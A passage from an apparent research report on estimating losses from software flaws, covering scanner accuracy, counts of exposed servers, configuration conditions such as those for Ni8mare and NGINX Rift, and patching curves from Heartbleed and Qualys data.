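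Shodan's test requests were much more reliable, but they missed many vulnerable endpoints. Nuclei confirmed more than 90% of the tags for 11 of the 17 CVEs, but for 10 of the 17 it found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable endpoints as Shodan. Similarly, for 8 of the 10 CVEs that could be compared, Nuclei confirmed more than 95% of ONYPHE's tags but found up to 104 times as many vulnerable endpoints. Shodan and ONYPHE disagreed on more detections than they agreed on for 8 of 10 CVEs. LeakIX agreed with the others on fewer than 2% of detections on average, probably because it mostly looks for other kinds of security problem.

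These comparisons can't establish which tool was right, because nobody asked the owners of the systems. Nuclei can be wrong too. For one flaw in the print-management program PaperCut, it found nothing, while Shodan reported 51 vulnerable endpoints and ONYPHE reported 3, so the Nuclei test was probably broken. For another flaw, adding one more web address to the test uncovered 200 more vulnerable systems. A firewall can also block the test request to a system that is still unpatched.

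So the researchers also ran a small experiment in which they knew which systems were vulnerable. They put 43 isolated copies of various programs on the internet for a week, 19 of them vulnerable to one of 10 CVEs and 24 not. LeakIX barely scanned them, so it has no score.

| | Nuclei | Shodan | ONYPHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs covered | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Vulnerable copies it tagged | 15 of 19 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
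| Safe copies it tagged by mistake | 0 of 24 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 5 |
| Precision | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Recall | 79% | 75% | 100% |

Precision is the share of tags that are correct, and recall is the share of vulnerable systems that get a tag. Shodan returned no result for nine of the copies, and the study left these out of Shodan's score. Three of the nine were vulnerable, so counting them as misses lowers Shodan's recall to 12 of 19, or 63%.

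### Correcting a count

Multiplying the number of tags by the precision gives the number of correct tags. These are only the vulnerable systems that the scanner caught, so dividing by the recall gives the total:

True count = tagged count × precision / recall

Suppose that a service reports 1,000 vulnerable systems. The answer depends heavily on the method:

- If 95% of the tags are false, as for most of the banner tags in the Delft study, about 50 are real, ignoring any that the scanner missed.
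- At 80% precision and full recall, ONYPHE's result in the experiment, the true count is 800.
- At full precision and 79% recall, Nuclei's result, it is about 1,270.

The figure of 50 is probably too low, because the banner tags also missed most of the vulnerable systems that Nuclei found. If the tags caught only a tenth of the vulnerable systems, the true count would be 50 / 0.1, or 500. False alarms and misses partly cancel out in a harm estimate, because only the total matters. With Shodan's 86% precision and 75% recall, 1,000 tags correspond to about 1,140 vulnerable systems. Both kinds of error still matter to a security team that has to find its own vulnerable servers.

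The precision measured in the experiment shouldn't be applied to the internet, though, because precision depends on how common vulnerable systems are among those the scanner checks. ONYPHE, which used banners for both of its CVEs, tagged all four vulnerable copies and one of the five safe ones. Its precision was therefore 80% in an experiment where nearly half the systems were vulnerable. If it checked 10,000 servers of which only 1% were vulnerable, the same rates would lead it to tag all 100 vulnerable servers and a fifth of the 9,900 safe ones, or 1,980. Its precision would then be 100 / 2,080, or about 5%. One mistake in five trials is very thin evidence for an error rate, but the calculation shows that the experiment and the internet comparison don't necessarily contradict each other.

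Average recall can also mislead. Nuclei averaged 79%, but its recall was zero for two CVEs and close to 100% for the other eight. All four of its misses came from the two CVEs, whose tests did not work. For the other eight, it found every vulnerable copy, with occasional lapses in individual scans. Anyone estimating the harm from a particular flaw should check that its test works on a copy known to be vulnerable.

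*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of servers that connect AI models to outside tools, corrects for false positives separately for each kind of finding. The researchers checked 42 findings of each kind by hand. Overall, 56% were correct, but the share ranged from 17% to 93% depending on the kind. Among 1,000 findings of a single kind, 170 would be real at the lowest rate and 930 at the highest, while the overall rate would give an estimate of 560 in both cases. Checking 42 findings takes little work and is enough to estimate the share that are correct to within about 15 percentage points.

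The Delft study measured recall only among systems that Shodan had already found. If a scanner finds 62% of the relevant systems and correctly tags 79% of the vulnerable ones among them, its overall recall is 0.62 × 0.79, or 49%. A thousand correct tags would then correspond to about 2,040 vulnerable systems.

### Systems that scans don't see

A scanner on the open internet can't contact computers inside a company's network. Attackers usually can't either until they have a foothold in the network, after which they may be able to reach all of its computers. For a flaw in internal software, N therefore depends on how many networks attackers have already entered. But a firewall doesn't always make a system unreachable. Shadowserver warns that attackers could use one flaw in Synology storage devices through Synology's cloud service, even if the device is behind a firewall. Shadowserver's count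 of exposed devices is therefore too low for that flaw.

Browsers and phones don't normally accept connections from unknown computers, so a scan finds almost none of them. But an attacker can deliver an exploit through the websites their users visit or the messages they open, so nearly every copy in use is potentially reachable. A scan-based estimate of N would therefore be close to zero for some of the most widely used software in the world. Vendors have better data because browsers and phones regularly contact them to check for updates. A vendor can count the active copies of each version and use those counts to estimate both N and u.

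Libraries, which are pieces of code that developers build into other programs, are another gap because they usually have no banner of their own. React2Shell was a flaw in a library, and Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) advises owners to look through the installed packages on each server. Microsoft's security software also detected React applications on tens of thousands of devices in several thousand organisations. That count includes devices that the flaw didn't affect, and it covers only Microsoft's customers. If a security company's product covers 15% of the relevant computers and detects a certain library on 3,000 of them, the total is about 20,000. This assumes that the company's customers are typical, and organisations that pay for security software may not be.

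Software inventories provide similar data from inside one organisation. A small program on each computer lists the installed packages, including those that no outside scanner could detect. *HAVE* (2026), which proposes a tool that tests flaws from inside a computer, points out that these inventories don't show whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable code. The paper also warns that outside scans can be dangerous for industrial equipment, since unexpected traffic may trigger a safety fault. For such equipment, an inventory may be the only acceptable option.

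If there is no telemetry or inventory, vendors' sales and installation figures give a rough upper limit on the number of exposed systems. They include copies that customers have stopped using and copies that no attacker can reach, so they need to be reduced to account for both.

Scans also cover little of IPv6, the newer address system, because it has far too many addresses for anyone to try them all. Shadowserver scans about 1.07 billion of them, and its *News & Insights* explained in 2022 that it works from a list of addresses it has seen in use. This gap probably matters less than it sounds, because most IPv6 services also have an IPv4 address, where a normal scan finds them, as Durumeric and colleagues note. Attackers have the same difficulty searching IPv6 as researchers do. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) recorded traffic to a range of IPv6 addresses that the researchers controlled.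 Scanning rose about tenfold when they put the range on a public list of active addresses, and tenfold again when they registered web certificates for it.

Even well-known IPv6 addresses are scanned less than IPv4 addresses. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) reports 46.8 million scans received by its servers in 29 countries over 20 days in August 2026. The servers' IPv6 addresses were public, but 92% of the scans came over IPv4. A server with only an unlisted IPv6 address is technically reachable, but a criminal looking for any victim is unlikely to find it, while a spy who already knows its name could.

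### Websites that share an address

One server can host many websites at a single address, and most web services respond properly only to a visitor who asks for them by name. A scanner that contacts only the address may get an empty page and miss a vulnerable site behind it. Censys therefore also collects names from public records of web certificates and scans the sites under those names.

The React2Shell counts show how much scanning methods can affect estimates of exposure. Techlomedia's *Critical Web Vulnerability ‘React2Shell’ Now Actively Exploited, 77,000+ Servers Still Exposed* gives an early Shadowserver count of 77,664 vulnerable addresses. By 8 December 2025, according to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*, Shadowserver had identified more than 165,000 addresses and 644,000 domain names. The number of addresses had doubled even though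 a patch was available. Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* attributes the rise to better scanning, so the difference between the two counts can't be used to estimate how quickly owners patched.

Counting 644,000 domains instead of 165,000 addresses raises the estimated loss by a factor of about four. Either count can be right, but N has to count the same unit that L assigns a loss to. If L is the cost of cleaning up one server, addresses are the better unit. Domains are better if each one belongs to a different business that would lose its own customer data.

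### Decoys

Security researchers run decoy systems, called honeypots, to attract and record attacks. A honeypot imitates vulnerable software, so it can pass even a test request. An estimate of harm should leave honeypots out because nobody loses anything when an attacker breaks into one. If 300 of 2,000 tagged booking servers are honeypots, the precision is at most 85%.

A few hosts that appear to run services they don't can greatly inflate a scan's count. Durumeric and colleagues found that 0.2% of the hosts in their sample gave nearly identical answers on more than 20 ports. If a million hosts each ran two real services, and 0.2% of them (2,000) answered on all 65,000 ports, those hosts would add 130 million false services to the two million real ones. Censys's researchers removed such hosts before measuring coverage, and a count that includes them is nearly useless for unusual ports.

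Decoys seem to be less of a problem for counts of a specific flaw. Huang and colleagues found that Shodan had identified only one decoy among 69,369 addresses it had tagged through test requests. Shodan may have missed others, because a well-made decoy is difficult to recognise. The researchers left decoys in their data because they were comparing scanners, and a decoy that behaves like a vulnerable system is a fair test of a scanner.

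### From addresses to organisations

Much of the data on losses is per organisation, because a company usually reports a single breach no matter how many of its servers the attackers entered. To use this data, we have to convert the number of systems into a number of organisations.

An address and the system using it often have different owners. The security ratings company Bitsight assigns 87% of its scan observations to technology firms. Its *All Global Observations Footprint* explains that service providers are over-represented because they own the infrastructure their customers use. A dental practice that rents a server would appear as part of a large hosting company, so an estimate based on the address would use the wrong L.

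The security consultancy SRLabs started instead from a list of companies. In *Global Deep Scans*, Bräunlein and Melette used ownership records, web certificates and manual searches to match about 4,000 companies to 270 million addresses. They left out cloud and internet providers, whose addresses are mostly used by their customers. Only 827,000 of the 270 million addresses were active, so the number of addresses a company owns is a poor guide to its exposure.

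SRLabs' *The Hackability of organizations can be measured and compared* (2018) reports that, for every million active addresses, 2,154 VMware ESXi servers were unnecessarily open to the internet, 297 systems had weak passwords, and 103 ran a vulnerable version of the web software ColdFusion. Companies with more exposed systems had more problems, but the number of problems grew more slowly than revenue. Per thousand exposed systems, European companies scored 52 on SRLabs' scale of how easy they would be to hack, compared with 39 for North American companies. The paper acknowledges that an outside scan gives no direct information about staff computers or how easily employees can be deceived. The method still works, but the rates are now too old to use.

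The ESXi rate implies about 1,780 exposed servers in the sample. The average company had about 207 active addresses. If every company had that many and the exposed servers were spread at random, the share of companies with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.002154)^207, or about 36%, which is roughly 1,440 companies. But some companies have thousands of addresses and others have a handful, and an administrator who leaves one server open is likely to leave others open too. Both patterns would concentrate the servers in fewer companies, perhaps several hundred. Multiplying 1,780 by the loss per company would count many of those companies more than once.

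## How configuration decides whether a flaw can be used

A count of servers running an affected version usually overstates how many an attacker could break into. The factor c, the share of reachable systems whose settings make the flaw usable, corrects for this. For two well-known flaws of 2026, c may have been far below 1%, so leaving it out could inflate an estimate a hundredfold or more.

### Why an affected version may be safe

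The flaw in the dentists' booking program is in the code that checks patient logins. A practice that has switched off patient login runs the same faulty version, but a stranger's request never reaches the faulty code.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the network file system (NFS) of FreeBSD, an operating system that runs mainly on servers. Computers use NFS to share files. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaw lets anyone take full control of a machine running NFS. According to FreeBSD's advisory (2026), however, the operating system's core is vulnerable only if it has loaded a module that NFS uses for logins through a system called Kerberos. The advisory gives no count of servers with the module, so an estimate for this flaw has to treat c as unknown.

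Some flaws work only for a user who has logged in. The FreeBSD advisory is inconsistent about whether its flaw requires a login. According to its problem description, the attacker doesn't have to log in first, but its impact statement refers to an "authenticated user". Carlini and colleagues' exploit works without a login, which is better evidence than either sentence. A login requirement gives little protection on a site where anyone can open an account.

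A firewall can also block the malicious request while letting ordinary ones through. The server still responds to scanners, so it is still counted. The six-factor formula accounts for firewalls in s, so an estimate that has already lowered s for them should not also lower c.

Many systems also have memory protections, which make it harder to turn a memory error into control of the machine. One of them, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that would otherwise take over the program often crashes it instead. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layered defences. Mythos Preview did succeed with attacks that start from an account on the machine. On FreeBSD, the usual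 protections happened not to cover the faulty code.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken protections that only make an attack tedious, since a model can get through tedious steps quickly. For flaws behind such protections, c could rise as models improve, even if no owner changes a setting. Better models would not make a flaw usable if the feature containing it is switched off.

### Fixes that don't change the version number

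Companies that distribute Linux often backport security fixes, which means they copy a fix into the older version of a program that their customers already run. Customers get the fix without the disruption of a new version, but the version number stays the same, so a scanner may still tag the server as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues mention backporting as one reason that tags based on version numbers can be wrong.

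OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, is a rare case where the effect can be measured. On Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, its banner often includes the distributor's patch number as well as the OpenSSH version. West and Moore, in *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns*, compared the two using Censys scans from 2015 to 2020. Of the 4.8 million Ubuntu servers that showed both in August 2020, 80% were more than three years out of date judging by the OpenSSH version, but about 80% were up to date judging by the patch number.

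West and Moore conclude that the owners of those servers patch immediately, which seems to overstate their speed. The last backport in their list of flaws dates from February 2019, so many owners may have had 18 months to install it. West and Moore also found that at any given time, 40% to 80% of the servers that could have fixed a flaw with a backport had not done so. The comparison is good evidence that version numbers exaggerate the problem, but weaker evidence that owners patch quickly.

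Backports can also be missing or late. Of the 27 OpenSSH flaws that West and Moore examined, 7 never got a backported fix on Ubuntu, although one of the 7 was disputed as a flaw. For another flaw, the backport came 383 days after the CVE entry. More than a million servers then installed it rapidly, but until then even an owner who accepted every Ubuntu update was vulnerable.

Suppose the banners of a million servers show an affected version. If the distributor has backported the fix and 80% of the servers have installed it, 200,000 are vulnerable. If there is no backport, all one million are vulnerable, though the banners may look identical. A server with the backport counts as patched, so the correction for backports belongs in u. It is needed when u is estimated from version numbers, but not when u comes from the distributor's patch records.

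For most distributors, an outsider can't correct for backported fixes. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, for example, relies heavily on backports but doesn't show them in the banner. In *OpenSSH deployment trivia*, Bern replied to a count of 6,783,467 servers still reporting OpenSSH 7.4 by pointing to a machine that reports 7.4 and still receives security fixes. The count doesn't show how many of the other servers also still receive them.

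### Ni8mare

The program n8n automates office tasks, such as copying orders from a web form into a spreadsheet. On 7 January 2026, a flaw in it nicknamed Ni8mare became public with the maximum severity score of 10.

The published counts were all large but varied widely. The security company Cyera, which wrote the technical description of the flaw, estimated that 100,000 servers were exposed, according to SOCRadar. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reported Shadowserver's figure of almost 60,000 copies still vulnerable. Censys found 26,512 hosts, which it identified by version number alone.

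None of these counts accounted for the settings that an attack needs. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), an analysis from the security company Horizon3.ai, lists two. The server must have a form that anyone can open without logging in, and the attacker must have some way to read the files that the flaw exposes. A chatbot with access to the server's files would meet the second requirement, but a default installation doesn't have one. King searched Shodan and found more than 70,000 copies of n8n, of which 76 (about 0.1%) showed the chatbot component.

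The number of exploitable servers could be lower or higher than 76. Some of the 76 may have had the patch, or a chatbot that can't read files. But a chatbot is only one way to read the files, and King warns that the search terms were not exhaustive. Horizon3.ai also checked its own customers and found none with vulnerable settings, but King doesn't say how many customers there were. If there were 100, c could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or roughly 800 of the hosts that Censys counted, which is less than a hundredth of Cyera's 100,000.

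An attacker may also combine flaws. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* lists four other n8n flaws that require a login. An attacker can use Ni8mare to get administrator access, which meets that requirement, and then use some of the other flaws to run code. If c for those four flaws counted only attackers with a password, it would be too low on any server where Ni8mare works.

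### NGINX Rift

NGINX is one of the most common web servers. In May 2026 F5, which maintains it, disclosed a flaw known as NGINX Rift that had been in the code since 2008. The flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 on the newest severity scale. Researchers at the company depthfirst reported finding it with an autonomous code-scanning system, according to CyCognito's *Emerging Threat*.

The NGINX flaw CVE-2026-42945 affects only servers with a particular combination of rewrite rules, settings that turn the web address a visitor requests into a different one. Sources disagree on how common the combination is. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)* quotes a description of it as "a common configuration pattern", and Akamai called it "specific, yet common", but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42945* describes it as "specific, non-default". The security firm VulnCheck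 found roughly 5.7 million internet-facing servers running a potentially vulnerable version, but cautioned in SecurityWeek that attackers could probably exploit fewer.

Calif's *Needle in a haystack* measured how common the dangerous combination is instead of relying on these opinions. Its researchers collected 35,633 NGINX configuration files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and searched them with a program they wrote. The program flagged files in several dozen projects. Most were deliberate reproductions of the flaw, test files for other scanners, or tutorials. One was a real configuration, from a web framework that its developers last updated in 2011 and that apparently nobody uses.

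For one variant of the flaw, the program found 29 matches. Automatic filters cut these to 7, and manual review eliminated all 7 because in each case the first rule could never produce an address that the second would accept. An estimate of c based on the raw matches would have been far too high.

One file in 35,633 is 0.003%, or about 160 of the 5.7 million servers. Because this estimate rests on a single case, chance alone would allow anything from about 4 to 890. The choice of sample is a bigger problem. As Calif acknowledges, GitHub has many examples and small projects, while companies tend to keep complicated rewrite rules private. One file could also be used on many servers, since a hosting company could copy it to thousands of machines. But even if the combination were 100 times as common on real servers, it would affect 16,000 of them, or 0.3% of the 5.7 million.

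What an attacker can do to those servers also depends on whether ASLR is on. According to F5's original advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, an attacker can use the flaw to crash part of the server, but can run code only if ASLR is off. Most NGINX servers have ASLR on by default. By late June, *CVE-2026-42945* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also listed running code as possible for attackers who can bypass ASLR.

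Suppose that 160 servers have the rewrite rules and that ASLR is off on 5% of them (an invented share). Under the advisory's first wording, attackers could take over 8 servers and only crash the other 152. If they learn to bypass ASLR reliably, they could take over all 160. A restart does much less harm than a takeover, so an estimate needs a separate c and L for each outcome. Analysts should also revisit the c for takeovers when the advisory changes. The c for crashes stays the same until owners edit their rewrite rules.

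### Choosing a value for c

An estimate should not apply c when the scan has already tested for the flaw itself. This mistake is harder to spot when the scan has checked only some of the conditions. In that case, c should be the share of systems that passed those checks that also meet the remaining conditions. For example, King's 76 copies of n8n all have the chatbot component. If half of them also have a public form and a chatbot that can read files, the estimate is 38. Multiplying the 76 by the original 0.1% would wrongly give less than one server.

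c should also be measured only on internet-facing systems, because their owners set them up differently from other installations. Of the 20,000 booking servers on the open internet, 5,000 have the risky setting, so c is 0.25. Suppose that another 40,000 practices keep the program on an internal network, where patients can't reach it, and that only 400 of them have the setting on. A survey of all 60,000 would find it on 9%, which would imply 1,800 risky servers on the open internet instead of the actual 5,000. The setting is more common on those servers because their owners put them online so that patients could log in, and the flaw is in the login feature.

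Internet-facing systems also differ by hosting provider. West and Moore found that Ubuntu servers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about a third of the total, had more recent patches than the rest. Their data cover patches rather than settings, but a sample drawn only from large cloud providers could give too favorable a picture of both.

### Systems that need no flaw

Configuration can also make a system less safe than its version number suggests. Some systems still have their default password, some databases accept any connection, and some control panels have no login. Attackers can get into these systems without an exploit, and patches don't help. In the formula, u is 1 until the owner changes the setting, and attackers need no time to develop an exploit.

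The best measurements are for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Censys (2024) found more than 145,000 of these services on the open internet, over 48,000 of them in the United States. In total, the services ran on about 129,000 hosts, since one host can run several. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives about 134,000 hosts for early 2026, a rise of roughly 4%.

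Other scanners give very different totals. The SANS Internet Storm Center compared counts of devices that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Censys detected 54,770, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300. Some of the detected systems are decoys. All of these counts are estimates of N. An exposed controller may have a good password, so c is the share of N that lets a stranger in.

In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into a controller at a remote pumping station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was an exposed Unitronics model known to ship with default passwords, according to Censys' *Research Report* (2024). Despite the publicity, the number of exposed Unitronics devices fell by just 2.8% between June 2025 and March 2026, according to Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2*, while exposure of another product it tracked fell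 by 30.9%.

A larger wave of attacks followed in July 2026, when CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems, as SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports. The FBI received reports from utilities in at least seven states. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses so operators could no longer monitor or control them, and some communities had to boil their water. CISA urged utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible.

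Most of the attacks CISA observed involved controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. About 70% of the hosts in Censys's 2026 count are on consumer and mobile networks, often because the equipment sits in an unstaffed place like a pump house or a well site. A survey of controllers in staffed factories would therefore be a poor source for c. The owners' records may be no better, since CISA warned that utilities may not have documented these modems or included them in routine scans.

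AI software is adding to the number of exposed services. Censys found 183,000 addresses linked to AI services in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is a 61% rise, but these counts don't show how many of the services lack a login.

A new flaw also does less extra harm when it affects systems that are already open to attack. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 exposed controllers have a default password, and that an AI model finds a flaw that works on 400 of the 1,000. If 250 of those 400 also have a default password, the flaw opens only 150 more to attack. Overlap on this scale is plausible, because an owner who never changed the password probably wasn't careful about other settings either. Even if the model never found a flaw, AI could increase the losses from the original 300 by helping attackers find them and log in to more of them. That increase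 would show up in q and s.

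## How quickly vulnerable systems are patched

Some owners never install a patch, so u(T), the share of systems still unpatched on day T, depends both on how fast most owners patch and on how many never do. A simple formula covers both:

u(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the number of days since the patch came out, and f is the share of systems that never get it. The half-life, h, is the time it takes for half of the rest to be patched. A curve like this is called a survival curve because it gives the share of the original group that remains at each point in time.

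For the dentists' booking program, f = 0.1 and h = 19 days would give the value used earlier, u = 0.4 at day 30. After one day u would be 0.97, and after a year it would be 0.10, so 500 of the 5,000 servers with the risky setting would still be vulnerable. If f were 0 and the half-life were the same, the formula would predict that every server had the patch by then.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw announced in 2014, shows why the formula needs f. It was in OpenSSL, a library that many servers use to encrypt their connections, and it let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and private keys. The patch came out with the announcement on 7 April, and the flaw was soon in the news around the world. Robert Graham, who ran Errata Security, scanned the internet for vulnerable servers three times. *Despite patching efforts 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed*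 (Constantin, 2014) gives the first two counts, and SecurityWeek gives the third.

| Scan | Vulnerable servers | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the announcement | 615,268 | 615,268 |
| One month later | 318,239 | 318,239 |
| Two months later | 309,197 | about 165,000 |

The number fell by about 297,000 in the first month and 9,000 in the second. The formula fits these counts when the half-life h is about 6 days and f is about 0.50, which means that about half the servers got the patch quickly and the other half hardly changed. Three counts are just enough to work out h and f, so they can't also be used to test whether the formula has the right shape.

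The first month's drop may be partly an error. Computerworld reports that Graham found 28 million systems with this kind of encryption in April and noticeably fewer in May. If the later scans missed some vulnerable servers, more than half were still unpatched.

Data in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) give an f of about 0.3, lower than Graham's 0.5. The researchers tested fresh random samples of internet addresses every eight hours. They estimated that 2.0 million web servers were vulnerable two days after the announcement, more than three times Graham's first count. By early June, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers had fallen from 6.0% to 1.9%, so about 32% of the servers vulnerable on day two were still unpatched. The scanner missed up to a tenth of vulnerable servers, but it missed them at random, so the ratio is hardly affected. This estimate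 of f is probably better than Graham's because it rests on many more scans.

The value of f also depends on when the count starts. Among the million most popular websites, Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of those with encryption were vulnerable at first. Two days later 11.5% were, and by early June 3.1%. The sites still vulnerable in June were 27% of those vulnerable on day two, but only 6% to 13% of those vulnerable at the announcement, because most of the owners who ever patched did so within 48 hours. All of the top 500 sites were patched within those 48 hours. An estimate that starts from a scan on day two should use 27%, and one that starts from the number of sites running the software before the announcement should use 6% to 13%.

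The real curve also fell in steps. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies, held more than half of the vulnerable servers. When a few of these companies patched their machines in bulk on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day. For software that runs mostly at a few large hosts, u depends on when those hosts patch, so an average half-life could be badly wrong.

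### Why some systems stay unpatched

Durumeric and colleagues scanned the whole internet on 24 April and found 588,686 vulnerable systems. Of these, 56% were embedded devices, such as printers, cameras and firewalls. Administrators probably had no way to patch many of these devices at the time. For devices like these, f depends on the manufacturer.

For the rest, the researchers looked up the contact address for each network with vulnerable servers and randomly split the 4,648 contacts into two groups. The first group got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable servers and a link to instructions. The second group got the same email nine days later. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of the second, so the email made contacts 47% more likely to do so. After the second mailing, the share rose to about 57% in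 both groups.

The experiment is good evidence that some late patching is avoidable. It doesn't show how far u fell, because a contact with a thousand vulnerable servers counted as a success after patching one. All 17 contacts who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it. Their most common explanations for the servers they hadn't patched were that they didn't control them or that their own scans had missed them.

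Some of the harm also outlasts the patch. An attacker who had already copied a server's private key could keep using it until the owner replaced the key and cancelled the old certificate, the file used to verify the site's identity. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable on day two, 73% installed the patch within the month, but only 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those kept the same key. An estimate that counts only unpatched systems would miss losses from stolen keys. Those losses belong in L, the loss per compromise, for every server that attackers reached before the patch.

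### Recent patching curves

The largest recent data set on patching comes from Qualys, which supplied it for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on 1.01 billion records of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) from four years, where each record is one flaw on one machine. In the latest year, November 2024 to October 2025, the median record that somebody eventually closed was closed 13 days after CISA listed the flaw. After a year, 9% were still open. If we use these two figures as h and f, we can compare the formula with the measured curve:

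| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open (measured) | Formula with h = 13, f = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 72% |
| 28 | 35% | 29% |
| 91 | 21% | 10% |
| 182 | 13% | 9% |
| 364 | 9% | 9% |

The formula is fairly accurate for the first month, but at three months the measured unpatched share is twice what the formula gives, probably because some owners patch much faster than others. Owners whose patching half-life is a few days finish early, so most of the remaining systems belong to owners whose half-life is months. For an exploit that arrives after day 30, u should therefore be taken from a measured curve if one exists.

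Measured curves can also disagree. The main part of the same Qualys report gives 12% of critical KEVs still open at 90 days in 2025, but the appendix gives 21% at 91 days. The two figures cover slightly different months and may cover different flaws, but according to the report they should differ only slightly. For a flaw three months old, trying both values seems safer than picking one.

The data have three other limitations. They count days from when CISA lists a flaw, which is often some time after the patch came out. More systems would still be vulnerable seven days after the patch than seven days after the listing, so using the table with a T counted from the patch would make u too low. The data also cover only Qualys customers, who pay for a service that finds their unpatched machines, and flaws that CISA has told everybody to fix first. Patching is probably slower among owners without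 such a service and for flaws that aren't on the list. Finally, most of these machines are not on the open internet, but u should describe the ones that are.

Patching has recently slowed by this measure. At day 28, 35% of records were still open in the latest year, up from 27% the year before. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, blames the growth in workload described earlier. But Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching, and the cause could also be that more of the latest year's flaws were in products that are slow to patch.

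The share of flaws fixed within a week has hardly changed in four years. In every year, between 58% and 63% of records were still open a week after a scanner first detected the flaw on a machine. So if attackers have an exploit within a week, u is likely to be at least 0.6 for an organisation like these, however patching changed after the first week.

### Which average to use

Reports often summarise patching speed as a single number, but these figures can differ by a factor of five for the same year. For the latest year, Qualys gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for organisations to completely resolve a known exploited vulnerability (KEV), up from 32 the year before. On the survival curve, half of all records were closed about 18 days after the CISA listing.

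The 9-day median covers only records that have been closed. If a company patches 30 of its 100 servers in nine days and never patches the other 70, its median closure time is nine days, but u is 0.7. Verizon's 43 days includes the time taken to patch the last server. A company that patches 99 of 100 servers on the first day and the last one on day 43 has taken 43 days, although u was 0.01 for nearly all of that time. Neither number can replace u. The 9 days can be used for h if time is measured from detection, but f then has to come from another source.

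### Differences between products

Computers that people use directly get patched much faster than the equipment behind them. Qualys compared the median time to close each of 52 well-known KEVs from the past four years. For laptops and other user devices, the median was consistently under 14 days. The last column of the table below shows the value of u at day 30 that these medians would imply, assuming f is 9% for every product.

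| Product | Median days to close | Implied u at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User devices | up to 14 | up to 30% |
| Veeam (backup software) | 116 | 85% |
| WebLogic (runs business applications) | 125 | 86% |
| F5 BIG-IP (directs network traffic), one of two flaws | 231 | 92% |
| Cisco IOS XE (runs network equipment) | 232 | 92% |

A faster exploit would therefore add much more to the expected loss for laptops than for network equipment, nearly all of which is still unpatched after a month. The 52 flaws are the ones for which Qualys had a complete history of attacks, so they may be more prominent than average, and the typical flaw in these products could take even longer to patch.

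Qualys attributes the slow patching of infrastructure to manual updates and the difficulty of taking systems offline. A laptop can restart overnight, but updating a router may cut off a whole office, so the owner waits for a scheduled maintenance period. Firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network can also be slow to patch. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2025 edition found that organisations fully fixed about 54% of exploited flaws in such devices, in a median of 32 days. This was better than the 38% for all KEVs that year, perhaps because it is widely known that attackers target these devices.

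### Exposure over a long campaign

The six-factor formula uses u on a single day, T, which suits an attack that happens all at once. If attackers keep using an exploit for months, the total time that systems spend unpatched matters more. Over a year, this is the area under the curve:

Average days exposed ≈ 365 × f + (1 − f) × h / ln 2

With f = 0.09 and h = 13, the first term is 33 days and the second is 17. The 9% of systems that nobody patches account for about two thirds of the total exposure. Halving h would reduce exposure by about 8 days per system, and halving f would reduce it by about 16.

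Qualys made a similar measurement for Follina, a 2022 flaw that let attackers take over a Windows computer through a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable computers, which spent a combined 20,800 days unpatched after the flaw was announced, an average of 52 days each. About 70% of that time came after day 23, when more than half of the computers had the patch. The computers had also been exposed for a combined 12,000 days before the announcement, when some attackers were using the flaw and nobody could patch it.

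### How fast AI can turn a patch into an exploit

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly Anthropic's models could use that information, in one experiment on the Firefox browser and another on Windows. Specialists used to take weeks to write exploits for disclosed flaws. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

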